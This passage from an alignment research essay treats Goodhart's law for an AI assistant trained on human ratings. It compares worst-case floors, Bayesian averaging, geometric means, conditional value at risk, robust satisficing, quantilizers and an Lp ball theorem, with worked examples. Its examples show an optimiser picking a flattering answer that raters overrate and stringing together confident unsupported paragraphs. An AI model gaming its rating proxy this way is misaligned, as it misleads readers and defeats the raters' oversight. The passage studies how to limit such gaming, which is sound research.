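The bound also determines which extra ratings would help. If new ratings narrowed C to 9 ± 1, its lower bound would rise to 8 and the cautious optimiser would switch to it. Narrowing A to 2 ± 1 would change nothing, since B was already ahead. For an optimiser that maximises F, the ratings of A are the valuable ones, because they correct the error it was about to act on. A cautious optimiser doesn't need precise estimates of bad options, provided that their lower bounds are valid, but it needs a tight lower bound on at least one good option. If the data cover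 nothing like the best answers, a valid coarsening may have to score those answers so low that the optimiser never chooses them.

A nearly optimal lottery that Φ undervalues only slightly limits the loss when Φ badly undervalues the best one. Suppose some lottery is worth 1 less than the best available and Φ undervalues it by 1. The optimiser's choice is then at most 2 worse than the best, even if Φ scores the best lottery at −1,000.

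### Coarsening the ratings when the ratings are wrong

The 2024 proposal is to coarsen U, the ratings people would give, rather than V. If Φ(μ) ≤ μ(U) for every lottery μ, the same argument gives μ*(U) ≥ Φ(μ*), a lower bound on the expected rating. This protects the company from errors in predicting ratings, the gap between F and U.

It does not protect the company from errors in the ratings themselves. The third bracket of the regret formula, Φ(μ*) − μ*(V), can now be positive, though it is at most μ*(U) − μ*(V). The bound becomes

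μ(V) − μ*(V) ≤ [μ(V) − Φ(μ)] + [μ*(U) − μ*(V)].

The overestimate at the chosen lottery is back, but it now comes only from the raters.

Suppose the last column of the table showed the ratings people would give the three answers (2, 7 and 9) instead of the true values. B flatters the reader and is really worth 0, while the other two ratings are accurate. The cautious optimiser still picks B. B's rating of 7 is above its floor of 6, but its true value is 0, so the loss against C is 9. Further ratings of B would narrow its margin around 7 and increase the optimiser's confidence in the wrong answer.

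To restore the guarantee, the set must contain V as well. Suppose the company knows that raters overrate option x by at most w(x). It can then subtract the expected value of w from the score:

Φ′(μ) = Φ(μ) − μ(w).

The new score coarsens V, because μ(V) ≥ μ(U) − μ(w) ≥ Φ(μ) − μ(w). If the company suspects that raters overrate flattering answers by up to 7 points, B's score falls from 6 to −1. A and C stay at 1 and 4, so the optimiser picks C.

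The difficulty is finding w. If two possible true utilities would lead people to give the same ratings, the company can't tell them apart however many ratings it collects. It would need other evidence, such as the results of checking months later whether the advice had worked.

### Can a valid floor still leave things worse?

When the proxy omits something good, maximising it can lower the true value without taking it below the floor. In Neth's example, the proxy includes happiness x but omits beauty y. Beauty is never negative, so x is never more than x + y, and the proxy is itself a coarsening of V. Maximising the proxy from a status quo of 3 units of each good lowers the true value from 6 to about 4.25, which is the floor. This loss is consistent with the regret bound because the status quo's proxy value is 3, which is 3 less than its true value.

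If Φ scored the status quo at its full value, optimising Φ could never make things worse in expectation. The designer can arrange this by scoring improvements. Let the reference distribution ν represent the status quo, and let the score be the smallest improvement over ν under any function in the set:

Φ(μ) = inf [μ(f) − ν(f)], taken over all f in S.

The status quo scores 0, so the best lottery scores at least 0. If S contains V, then μ*(V) − ν(V) ≥ Φ(μ*) ≥ 0.

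In Neth's example, suppose S contains both x and x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. The optimiser then maximises the smaller of x − 3 and x + y − 6. Under the budget 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the best choice is to keep beauty at 3 and raise happiness to about 3.58. The total rises from 6 to about 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. If S contained only x, the optimiser would still give up all the beauty. The score would rise by 1.25 while the true value fell by 1.75. This happens because a function that omits beauty can understate the status quo by more than it understates the alternative.

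## Why the worst case and not an average?

Taking the worst case over an uncertainty set ignores how likely each function in the set is. A candidate that the company thinks is almost certainly right counts the same as one it considers a remote possibility. A Bayesian would instead give each candidate a probability and maximise the probability-weighted average.

### What correct beliefs achieve

The Bayesian argument is a strong one. *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, derives it by treating V as an unknown with a probability distribution and the ratings U as evidence about it. For ratings u and option x, let

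f(u, x) = E[V(x) | U = u].

This is the posterior expectation, the average true value of x given the ratings. The Bayesian chooses the option x\*(u) for which it is highest. Once u is known, x\*(u) is a fixed option, so by the definition of f,

E[V(x\*(u)) | U = u] = f(u, x\*(u)).

Averaging over all the ratings that might have come in gives

E[V(x\*(U))] = E[f(U, x\*(U))].

The left side is the true value the Bayesian obtains on average, and the right side is the value the Bayesian predicts. They are equal, so the Bayesian no longer systematically overestimates. Any other rule based on the same ratings does no better on average, because for each u it picks an option whose posterior expectation is the same or lower.

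Unbiased ratings are right on average for a given true value V, but the choice depends on the rating U, so the chosen option's rating can still be too high on average. Smith and Winkler proposed correcting this optimiser's curse by choosing according to posterior expectations, which are right on average for a given U.

Suppose the true values of answers and the errors in their ratings are normally distributed, and the true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answer A has a rating of 4, with an error of standard deviation 3, and answer B has a rating of 2, with an error of standard deviation 0.5. An answer's expected value given its rating is the rating divided by one plus the error's variance. That makes A worth 4/10 = 0.4 and B worth 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the Bayesian picks B.

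The AI Safety Camp team also tried less convenient error distributions. In one, each option's error was normally distributed with a random standard deviation, so a few ratings were wildly wrong. The expected true value was highest for ratings fairly close to zero and fell back towards the prior mean for very high ones. A Bayesian who knew this would avoid the top-rated options without an extra rule requiring caution.

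Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that Goodhart problems largely disappear if the agent represents its uncertainty about the goal properly. He imagines a robot that crosses a room containing a baby and some vases. If its designers penalise it only for running over the baby, it runs over the vases. If it treats the baby as one example of what people value, and expects about one in six unfamiliar objects to matter, it goes round most of those objects.

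Uncertainty alone is not enough for this. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers the gap D = V − U. If D is exactly as likely as −D, its average is zero for every option and the agent simply maximises U. Now suppose the agent also knows that maximising U does harm, so that some default option b is truly better than the option a with the highest U. Then V(b) > V(a), which rearranges to

D(b) − D(a) > U(a) − U(b) ≥ 0.

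This rules out more than half of the possible gaps and breaks the symmetry, so the agent no longer just maximises U. But the restriction applies to only one option. A commenter on the post objected that the agent could move to another option that has a very high U and that it has learned nothing about.

### An estimated posterior is another proxy

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski replied to Armstrong that an average of several slightly wrong utility functions is itself slightly wrong. The average may be closer to V than any of the functions in it and may withstand more optimisation, but Demski sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

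In the example with A and B, suppose the company mistakenly believes that A's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its posterior expectation for A becomes 3.2, so it picks A, even though A is still worth 0.4 on average. When the company compares thousands of answers in this way, it tends to choose those whose reliability it has overestimated. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent could form beliefs about the errors in its beliefs, but those would contain errors too. The team doubts that further levels help, because if an agent's second distribution captured its knowledge better than the first, the agent would have done a poor job on the first.

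Demski argues that giving V a reasonable weight may not protect it, in answer to the common defence that a broad enough prior will give V such a weight. Suppose every candidate ranges from 0 to 1 and V has probability w. An option worth 0 under V and 1 under every other candidate scores 1 − w, while an option worth 1 under V and 0 under the others scores w. The chosen option is therefore certain to have some value under V only if w is above one half. Demski says this case is extreme, because candidates that fit the same evidence tend to agree about many options. Armstrong responded that it also assumes that true value rises roughly in line with resources. If V falls steeply when something essential runs short, an optimiser that gives V some weight will usually avoid that shortage.

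Demski puts more trust in calibration, which means that systematically raising or lowering the high estimates wouldn't improve them. A learner that has often seen its high estimates turn out too high can correct them. This correction deals with much of regressional Goodhart but does little for extremal Goodhart, where the learner has rarely or never seen values like the ones it is about to choose.

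Using the worst case requires less knowledge than using the Bayesian average, because the company doesn't need to know how probable V is. But the company can still leave V out of the set, so Demski's argument applies to the worst case too.

### Four rules and two candidates

Suppose there are two options and two candidate utilities, (1, 0) and (0, 4). If we choose the first option with probability p, the expected value is p under the first candidate and 4(1 − p) under the second.

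| Rule | Best p | Value if (1, 0) is right | Value if (0, 4) is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The equal-weight average is 2 − 1.5p, which is highest at p = 0. Maximising it gives the same choice as leaving out (1, 0), and would do so until that candidate's probability rose above 0.8. This threshold is higher than Demski's one half because the candidates here have different ranges.

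The worst case is the smaller of p and 4(1 − p), which peaks where the two are equal, at p = 0.8. The agent puts most of its probability on the option with less at stake, because a 20% chance of the other option already yields 0.8 under the second candidate.

The geometric mean is the square root of the product, 2√(p(1 − p)), and peaks at p = 0.5. It is zero whenever either candidate's score is zero, so maximising it never leaves a candidate with a score of zero.

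Minimax regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done under each candidate. The shortfall is 1 − p under the first candidate and 4p under the second. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.2, where both are 0.8. The rule favours the second option because the agent has more to lose by missing it.

### Units and zeros

These comparisons assume that a point under one candidate means the same as a point under the other. Decision theory doesn't normally support that assumption. As Neth notes, a utility function is usually unique only up to positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents.

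The worst case is sensitive to both changes. Subtracting 1,000 from the second candidate gives (−1000, −996), which represents the same preferences, but its expected value is far below the first candidate's for every lottery. The second candidate is then always the worst case, so the agent chooses p = 0. Subtracting only 4 would also make the agent choose p = 0, and adding 1 instead would move it to p = 1.

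Changing a candidate's units also changes the p that some rules choose. If the second candidate is (0, 400), the worst-case rule chooses p ≈ 0.998 and minimax regret chooses p ≈ 0.002. The geometric mean still chooses 0.5. The average still chooses 0, but it would choose 1 if the second candidate were (0, 0.04).

| Rule | Unaffected by adding a constant to one candidate? | Unaffected by rescaling one candidate? |
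|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean | No | Yes |
| Worst case | No | No |

Minimax regret avoids the first problem because it measures each candidate relative to that candidate's own best value, so adding a constant to a candidate changes nothing. It is equivalent to shifting each candidate so that its best value is zero, then applying the worst-case rule. Scoring improvements over a status quo, as in the example of happiness and beauty, applies the same rule but shifts each candidate to be zero at the status quo, which makes the status quo the benchmark.

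The best available option is an awkward benchmark because it depends on which other options are available. If we add a third option worth 10 under the first candidate and −1,000 under the second, the minimax-regret agent uses it only about 0.5% of the time, yet its probability of choosing the first option rises from 20% to 99.5%. The new option raises the benchmark under the first candidate to 10, so the agent now focuses mostly on reducing its shortfall there. The worst-case agent ignores the new option and stays at p = 0.8.

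None of the four rules avoids both problems unmodified. Taking the geometric mean of the improvements over a fixed status quo avoids both, as long as no candidate falls below its status quo value. Another remedy is to rescale every candidate to run from 0 to 1. The example then becomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is the same for every p, and the other three rules all choose p = 0.5. But rescaling makes the answer depend on which options are the best and the worst.

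How serious this problem is depends on where the candidates come from. If they are rival estimates of one quantity, such as the minutes an answer saves its reader, their units and zeros are meaningful and need no correction. If the company fitted them to raters' reports of which of two answers they preferred, the zeros are arbitrary, and the company must choose a benchmark before a worst case is meaningful.

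### From the minimum to the mean

Appel describes a family of rules, called Lp-averaging, that connects three of the four. Take candidates f₁ and f₂ that are never negative, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to one, and an exponent r of at most 1. (Appel writes p for the exponent.) The score of a lottery μ is

[w₁ · μ(f₁)ʳ + w₂ · μ(f₂)ʳ]^(1/r).

At r = 1 this is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as r goes to −∞ it becomes the minimum. With equal weights on (1, 0) and (0, 4), and r below 1, the best lottery satisfies

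p / (1 − p) = 4^(r/(r − 1)).

| Exponent r | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The answer at r = 1/2 matches minimax regret only by coincidence. Changing the 4 to another number could change every answer in the table except the one at r = 0, so the geometric mean is the only member of the family whose answer doesn't depend on the units.

Appel proves that every rule in the family gives an infrafunction, even when the inputs are infrafunctions rather than ordinary utilities. The key step is an inequality that makes the score concave. Under the geometric mean, for instance, each option scores 0 alone and an even mixture scores 1. The inputs must be non-negative because most of these averages have no sensible value otherwise; the geometric mean of −1 and 4, for example, would be the square root of −4.

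Appel didn't know which utility functions the geometric mean takes the worst case over. For a short list of candidates, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means supplies an answer. With two equally weighted candidates,

√(μ(f₁) · μ(f₂)) = inf ½[c · μ(f₁) + μ(f₂)/c], taken over all c > 0.

Multiplying one candidate by c and dividing the other by c changes their relative units. An agent that maximises the geometric mean therefore behaves as if it took an ordinary average but did not know the exchange rate between the candidates, and planned for the least favourable rate.

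The same score appears in bargaining theory. John Nash's bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if the talks failed. If failure is worth zero to everyone and the parties count equally, this is the lottery with the highest geometric mean. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Appel's proposal, interprets concavity in bargaining terms as a capacity for compromise, since someone who gets at least half the good from a 50% chance of what they want has room to share with others. Nash's solution identifies only the best agreement, whereas a geometric merger scores every lottery. The merger is also an infrafunction, so it can be an input to a further merger.

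Garrabrant also likes how the geometric mean handles extreme stakes. An ordinary average over an infinite list of candidates may not exist if they alternate between favouring one outcome and the other, with stakes that grow faster than their weights shrink. The geometric average of non-negative infrafunctions exists in such cases, provided that none is zero everywhere and only the relative sizes of scores matter.

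Garrabrant contrasts this interest in merging with Appel's and Kosoy's interest in guarantees, and the two aims lead to different rules. At p = 0.5 the geometric mean scores the lottery at 1, but if (1, 0) is right, the lottery's true value is 0.5. The minimum is the only rule in the family guaranteed never to overstate the true value when V is one of the candidates.

### Does the worst case paralyse an agent?

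A sceptic can object that nobody plans their day around the worst case, such as having a stroke in the next few seconds. The same difficulty arises for utilities. Adding a candidate utility function that gives both options −1,000 makes the worst case of every lottery −1,000, so the agent has no basis for choosing. If the new candidate instead gives them −1,000 and −999, it alone determines the agent's choice.

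The infra-Bayesian reply is that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and has a prior over the hypotheses. One hypothesis may put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke while leaving other things open. For utilities, suppose the company gives a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that V is (1, 0) or (0, 4), and 0.001 to the alarming candidate. The score is then

0.999 · min(p, 4(1 − p)) + 0.001 · (−999 − p),

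which still peaks at p = 0.8. The remote possibility no longer controls the choice. But the weights have to be sensible, which partly revives Demski's worry, and the floor now holds only on average over the hypotheses.

Infra-Bayesians also object to averaging. To take a genuine average over everything it doesn't know, an agent needs a prior that includes the world it lives in, and a limited computer can't represent such a world in full. But hypotheses that describe only some simple regularities and leave the rest open can still be true.

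Armstrong objects in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that the minimum discards what the designer knows about trade-offs. He supposes that some features of the world may be necessary, meaning that losing one makes the ordinary goods worthless. The agent knows how many are necessary but not which. If n out of N are, losing any one feature lowers the average by n/N of the ordinary value but lowers the minimum by all of it. Even if only one feature in a trillion trillion is necessary, an agent that maximises the minimum would refuse to risk any of them. If one has already been lost, the agent would give up almost all the ordinary value for a tiny chance of recovering that feature.

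Armstrong argues more broadly that any good reason for trusting the minimum is knowledge that the designer could build into the average and weigh against other considerations. He says he has not fully proven this.

Averaging works less well against an opponent. A comment on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* describes a driver who must cross a field that an enemy has mined to do the most damage. A driver who can't predict the enemy has to work out the worst arrangement of mines and choose a random mixture of routes against it. A designer is in a similar position, even though proxy error isn't deliberate, because selecting hard on F picks out F's overestimates. Demski likewise thinks that adversarial Goodhart calls for randomisation.

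An average of utility functions is itself an ordinary utility function, so it gives no reason to randomise. With weights of 0.8 on (1, 0) and 0.2 on (0, 4), the Bayesian is indifferent between all lotteries, and the slightest change in the weights makes either p = 0 or p = 1 optimal. Armstrong could answer that the Bayesian loses nothing by choosing one of these extremes, which is true if the weights are right.

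### Two rules in between

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages over the worst fraction α of cases. Applied to candidate utilities, it takes the candidates with the lowest expected values, up to a total probability of α, and averages those values. With equal probabilities on (1, 0) and (0, 4), any α up to one half gives the worst case, and α = 1 gives the ordinary average. The best p stays at 0.8 until α reaches 5/8, then drops to 0. The rule is equivalent to taking the worst case over all changes to the candidates' probabilities that multiply none of them by more than 1/α. It therefore suits a company that has probabilities but only partly trusts them. It is also an infrafunction.

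Robust satisficing, which Ben-Haim recommends as a response to the optimiser's curse, needs no probabilities. The worst-case rule fixes the size of the uncertainty set and looks for the highest floor. Robust satisficing fixes the floor and looks for the option that can tolerate the largest set. If an option has estimate F and margin of error s, and the company needs a value of at least G, the option's robustness is

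(F − G) / s,

or zero if that is negative. This is the number of margins by which the estimate could be too high before the option failed. For the three answers with estimates 10 ± 9, 8 ± 2 and 7 ± 3, a requirement of 6 gives robustness of 0.44, 1 and 0.33, so the company picks the second. Once the requirement rises above about 7.4, the first answer becomes the most robust, even though its estimate is the least reliable, because the others have too little room to fall short.

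Ben-Haim states a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the requirement. A decision-maker can then maximise the chance of success without knowing the probabilities. This holds, for example, when the errors all follow the same distribution once each is divided by its margin. The company must still know the relative sizes of the margins, which may be as hard to estimate as the values themselves for answers unlike any that people have rated.

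## Which error assumptions lead to quantilization?

A company can rarely list every way its ratings might be wrong, but it may be willing to assume a limit on their average error over the answers people ordinarily give. This limit defines an uncertainty set, which contains every utility function whose average difference from the proxy is within the limit. The strategy that does best in the worst case is to sample at random from the higher-scoring part of those ordinary answers. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already proposed this rule in *Quantilizers* (2016).

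### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer takes a reference distribution ν, a proxy U and a fraction q. It ranks the options by U, keeps the top fraction q of ν's probability, and samples from those options in proportion to ν. If ν is the distribution of answers people would write and q is 0.1, the quantilizer gives a random answer from the tenth that U rates highest. It imitates people when q = 1 and approaches the highest-scoring answer that people ever give as q shrinks towards zero.

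When several answers tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the leftover probability among them in proportion to ν, which avoids an arbitrary choice. If four equally likely answers score 10, 6, 6 and 0 and q is one half, the top answer gets probability 1/2 and the two tied answers get 1/4 each.

The quantilizer's probability of giving an answer, Q(x), is never more than ν(x)/q, and Taylor's guarantee follows from this cap. Let c(x) be a hidden cost of each answer, never negative, that U leaves out. Then

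Q(c) = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ ν(x)c(x)/q = ν(c)/q.

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of imitating ν. In MIRI's examples, this limit is 10 times for sampling from the top 10% and 100 times for sampling from the top 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows which answers are costly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with a single rotten one in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

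Taylor also proved that no other rule does better by this standard. Take any lottery μ and let t be the largest value of μ(x)/ν(x). If the whole hidden cost falls on the answer with that ratio, μ's expected cost is t times ν's. A rule can therefore guarantee a factor of 1/q only if it stays within the cap. Under the cap, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the top answer as much probability as the cap allows, then the next answer, and so on until the probability runs out.

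A maximiser does very badly by the same standard. If its chosen answer has a probability of one in a million under ν, the factor is a million. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that some compromises between optimising and imitating share this weakness. A rule that adds a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy score, then picks the option with the highest total, still puts all its probability on one option. When the options form a continuum, any single option may have probability zero under ν, and the possible loss then has no limit.

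Taylor presented quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. A satisficer accepts any option above some threshold, so it could meet the threshold by building a maximiser and handing it the task. A quantilizer will seldom do this if people seldom do it, because the cap limits how much more likely it is than people to choose any given option.

The guarantee limits expected cost only relative to the reference distribution, so if people already cause serious harm with noticeable probability, a factor of 100 may be intolerable. A very accurate model of one writer may also put nearly all its probability on one answer, which leaves little to select from. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem. A crude substitute is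 to draw N answers from ν and give the best-rated one. The assistant can only give an answer that appears among the N draws, so each answer's probability is at most N times what it was under ν, and the expected cost is at most N times as high.

### Quantilizing every step of a long task

The factor of 1/q applies to a single draw. If the assistant writes a ten-paragraph answer and quantilizes each paragraph separately with q = 0.1, each paragraph can be up to ten times as likely as it would be from a person, and the complete answer up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

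Suppose that one in ten of the paragraphs people write makes a confident claim without support, and that raters like these paragraphs best. One such paragraph does no harm, because the rest of the answer puts it in context, but an answer made up entirely of them misleads the reader completely and loses a million points. If people's paragraphs are independent of one another, a person writes a ten-paragraph answer of this kind once in ten billion attempts, so imitating people has an expected loss of 0.0001 points. The assistant chooses the paragraphs raters like best, so it writes such an answer every time and loses a million points.

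But quantilizing each paragraph raises the total cost by a factor of at most 10 if the total is the sum of the paragraphs' separate costs and earlier paragraphs don't affect what people write next. Taylor studied a case of this kind, a series of independent games. In long tasks, though, costs often depend on how the steps fit together, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle poorly.

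Kosoy worked out an intermediate case in 2018, for tasks in which actions move an agent between a finite number of states. The unknown cost is a sum of penalties for the states the agent visits. Her rule penalises the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a state to how often the reference policy does. In general this is not the same as sampling from a top fraction, because an agent can't freely choose how often it visits each state. An algorithm can compute the policy in polynomial time.

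The company could instead quantilize whole answers, which keeps the factor at 10 however long they are but gives much less optimisation. If the paragraphs' scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the top tenth average about 1.75 above the mean, so quantilizing ten paragraphs separately raises the total by about 17.5. The total has a standard deviation of only 3.16, so quantilizing whole answers raises it by about 5.5. To raise it by 17.5, the assistant would have to sample from roughly the top one in 26 million answers. The factor would then be 26 million, which is very large but still far below ten billion.

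### What uncertainty would justify a quantilizer?

In January 2016 Taylor described quantilizers in a second way, which makes them a special case of planning for the worst utility function. Suppose an agent knows only one thing about V, that the average size of the proxy error under ν is at most ε:

Σ ν(x)|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε.

Here U is whatever function the optimiser receives. If the company optimises its fitted model F, then F takes the place of U, and ε has to cover the raters' mistakes as well as the learning error.

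To find the worst case for a lottery μ, consider lowering V by d points at one answer. This uses up ν(x)d of the allowance ε and lowers the lottery's expected value by μ(x)d. The damage for each unit of allowance is therefore μ(x)/ν(x), and the worst case puts the whole error where this ratio is highest:

Φ(μ) = μ(U) − ε · max μ(x)/ν(x).

If μ gives any probability to an answer that never occurs under ν, the error there can be arbitrarily large without using any of the allowance, so the score is −∞.

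As an example, let ν give equal probability to four answers with proxy scores of 10, 6, 2 and 0.

| Lottery | Expected proxy score | Largest ratio to ν | Floor, ε = 0.5 | Floor, ε = 2.5 | Floor, ε = 3.5 | Floor, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer | 10 | 4 | **8** | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Top two equally | 8 | 2 | 7 | **3** | 1 | −2 |
| Top three equally | 6 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 | **1.33** | −0.67 |
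| All four equally | 4.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **−0.5** |

The top answer alone is best when ε is below 1. The top two are best from 1 to 3, the top three from 3 to 4.5, and the whole reference distribution above that. All four lotteries are quantilizers, with q equal to 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. At ε = 1, all the quantilizers with q from 1/4 to 1/2 tie.

So the fraction q depends on the size of the error, and a designer who picks q implicitly makes a claim about ε. Supporting that claim is a separate problem. *Embedded Agency* asks how to estimate the expected error. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilizing agents that learn from faulty rewards. It takes the threshold as given and leaves open when an agent could adjust it through experience.

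Imitation becomes optimal once ε exceeds the average amount by which scores under ν exceed the lowest score. In this example, that average is 4.5. Always choosing a single answer is optimal only while ε is below that answer's probability under ν times its lead over the runner-up, which is 0.25 × 4 = 1 here. With a million equally likely answers and the same lead of 4 points, the limit falls to 0.000004, so an agent with this kind of uncertainty and many options will hardly ever just maximise the proxy. Taylor's version also lets the agent do nothing, which is worth 0. At ε = 5 it should do nothing, because even the best lottery has a floor of −0.5.

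LessWrong lists a 2023 question about why quantilizers don't discard the very highest scores as well. A limit on the average error gives no special reason to distrust high scores. At any given cap, moving probability to a higher-scoring answer raises the expected score and leaves the penalty unchanged. A company that has a reason to distrust some high scores can lower them first, as with the flattering answers earlier. If it takes 9 points off the top answer, the four scores become 1, 6, 2 and 0. When ε is below 1, the best lottery then always picks the answer that used to be second.

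### The Lp ball theorem

The average is only one way to measure the size of an error. Given an error c(x), the Lp norm under ν is

‖c‖ₚ = (Σ ν(x)|c(x)|ᵖ)^(1/p), for p from 1 upwards.

At p = 1, this is the average size of the error. At p = 2, it is the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest error on any option that occurs under ν. Appel's Lp ball theorem gives the worst case and the best lottery for every such p. Quantilizers are the p = 1 case.

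The uncertainty set, or ball, contains every function g with ‖U − g‖ₚ ≤ ε. Let r(x) = μ(x)/ν(x), which mathematicians write dμ/dν, and let s be the exponent that satisfies 1/p + 1/s = 1. (Appel writes q for this exponent, but it has nothing to do with the quantile fraction q.) The theorem has two parts. The worst case is

Φ(μ) = μ(U) − ε‖r‖ₛ,

and the optimal lottery is proportional to

ν(x) · max(U(x) − b, 0)^(p−1)

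for some threshold b. At p = 1 the exponent p − 1 is zero, so every option above the threshold keeps its share under ν, as in a quantilizer. At p = 2 an option's share also grows in proportion to its height above the threshold. As p goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring option that occurs under ν.

For the first part, write g = U − c, where c has norm at most ε. The expected value of g under μ is μ(U) − μ(c), so the worst case is the error that makes μ(c) largest. Because μ(x) = ν(x)r(x),

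μ(c) = Σ ν(x)r(x)c(x) ≤ ‖r‖ₛ · ‖c‖ₚ ≤ ε‖r‖ₛ.

The first step is Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product of two functions by the product of their norms when the exponents are related as p and s are. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the error

c(x) = ε · (r(x)/‖r‖ₛ)^(s−1)

reaches the limit. Its norm is exactly ε, because (s − 1)p = s, and its expected value under μ is ε‖r‖ₛ. At p = 1 the worst error sits entirely on the answer with the highest ratio, and at p = ∞ every answer is worth ε less than its score.

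Appel finds the optimal lottery by considering small changes to it. If the lottery is optimal, moving a little probability from one of its options to another can't raise the score, so all of its options must have the same marginal value, b:

U(x) − ε · (r(x)/‖r‖ₛ)^(s−1) = b.

Rearranging shows that r(x) is proportional to (U(x) − b)^(1/(s−1)), where 1/(s − 1) = p − 1. Appel says this part of the proof is only as rigorous as a physics argument.

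For finite p, we can show directly that the theorem's lottery has the best possible guarantee. Let b satisfy ‖max(U − b, 0)‖ₚ = ε. Lowering every score above b to b then uses exactly the allowed error, so the set contains the function min(U, b). No option is worth more than b under that function, so no lottery can guarantee more than b. For the theorem's lottery, μ(U) − b and ε‖r‖ₛ both equal εᵖ/Z, where Z is the sum we divide by to make its probabilities add up to one. Its guaranteed score, μ(U) − ε‖r‖ₛ, is therefore exactly b. Solving the single equation for b thus gives both the threshold and the best guaranteed score.

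### Why the same ε means different things

With the four answers and ε = 2.5, the theorem gives the following lotteries.

| p | Probability of the top answer | Probability of the second | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 0.157 | 5.08 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 7.5 |

For p = 2, the threshold b satisfies ¼[(10 − b)² + (6 − b)²] = 2.5², which gives b ≈ 5.08. The top answer exceeds b by about 4.92 and the second by about 0.92, and their probabilities are proportional to these amounts.

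A larger p appears to offer both bolder choices and higher floors because a limit of 2.5 is then a much stronger assumption. The norm of an error never falls as p rises, so each ball lies inside the ones for smaller p. If the top answer is really worthless and the other three scores are right, the error is 10 points on one answer in four, and its norm is 2.5 at p = 1, 5 at p = 2 and 10 at p = ∞. At ε = 2.5, only the ball for p = 1 contains this error. If the company enlarges the other balls just enough to include it, the order of the floors reverses.

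| p | ε needed | Probabilities of the four answers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.61, 0.33, 0.05, 0 | 1.24 |
| ∞ | 10 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The enlarged balls also contain many other errors, so their floors are lower. At p = ∞ the optimiser still gives the worthless answer, because the set allows every answer to be 10 points worse than its score, which gives no reason to prefer another.

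Rare, large errors increase the difference. The earlier one-in-a-million answer, which scores 1,000 points too high, gives an error of 0.001 at p = 1, but 1 at p = 2 and 1,000 at p = ∞. A 1% quantilizer loses at most 0.1 points to this error. If the company's evidence is a small average error on ordinary answers, it is directly relevant to ε at p = 1 and much less informative about the other norms.

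The penalty at p = 2 has a familiar form. Since the average of r under ν is 1,

‖r‖₂² = Σ ν(x)r(x)² = 1 + Σ ν(x)(r(x) − 1)² = 1 + χ²(μ‖ν),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The worst case is therefore μ(U) − ε√(1 + χ²). Even imitation pays a penalty of ε, because the proxy may be wrong about ordinary answers too. The optimal lottery for p = 2 and ε = 2.5 has 1 + χ² of about 2.94.

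### Errors that cancel out

The condition for p = 1 limits the average size of the error, so rating one answer 5 points too low doesn't cancel out rating another 5 points too high. However, only overrating affects the floor. Replacing |U − V| with max(U − V, 0) wouldn't change any lottery's score, because a function that makes some answers better than their ratings is never the worst case.

Carey starts from weaker information. He writes V = U + I, where I is everything the proxy leaves out, and assumes only that ν(I) ≥ −k. On average over human demonstrations, then, the true value falls short of the proxy by at most k. The idea is that good teachers may leave something out of their instructions but will still show it in their behaviour. Overrating and underrating can now offset each other. If the proxy never underrates an option by more than c, a quantilizer Q guarantees

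Q(V) ≥ Q(U) − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

With q = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the possible loss is 1 point if the proxy never underrates an answer. If the proxy may underrate answers by up to 1 point, the possible loss rises to 10 points, because underrated answers can offset overrated ones in the average.

A quantilizer loses its advantage if the proxy can underrate answers without limit. Carey considers the case in which the true value may exceed the proxy by any amount but never falls short of it by more than c. Imitation then guarantees ν(U) − k, and maximisation guarantees the highest proxy score minus c. For the four answers with k = 1 and c = 5, these guarantees are 3.5 and 5. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 guarantees only 3, because its two answers may both be worth 5 points less than their scores while the two it never gives are worth enough more than theirs to keep the average shortfall within k. If errors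 have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

A finding that ratings are right on average over ordinary answers doesn't support quantilization, because large overestimates and underestimates could cancel out. The company needs to know how large the overestimates are, or have some other reason to think that serious underrating is rare.

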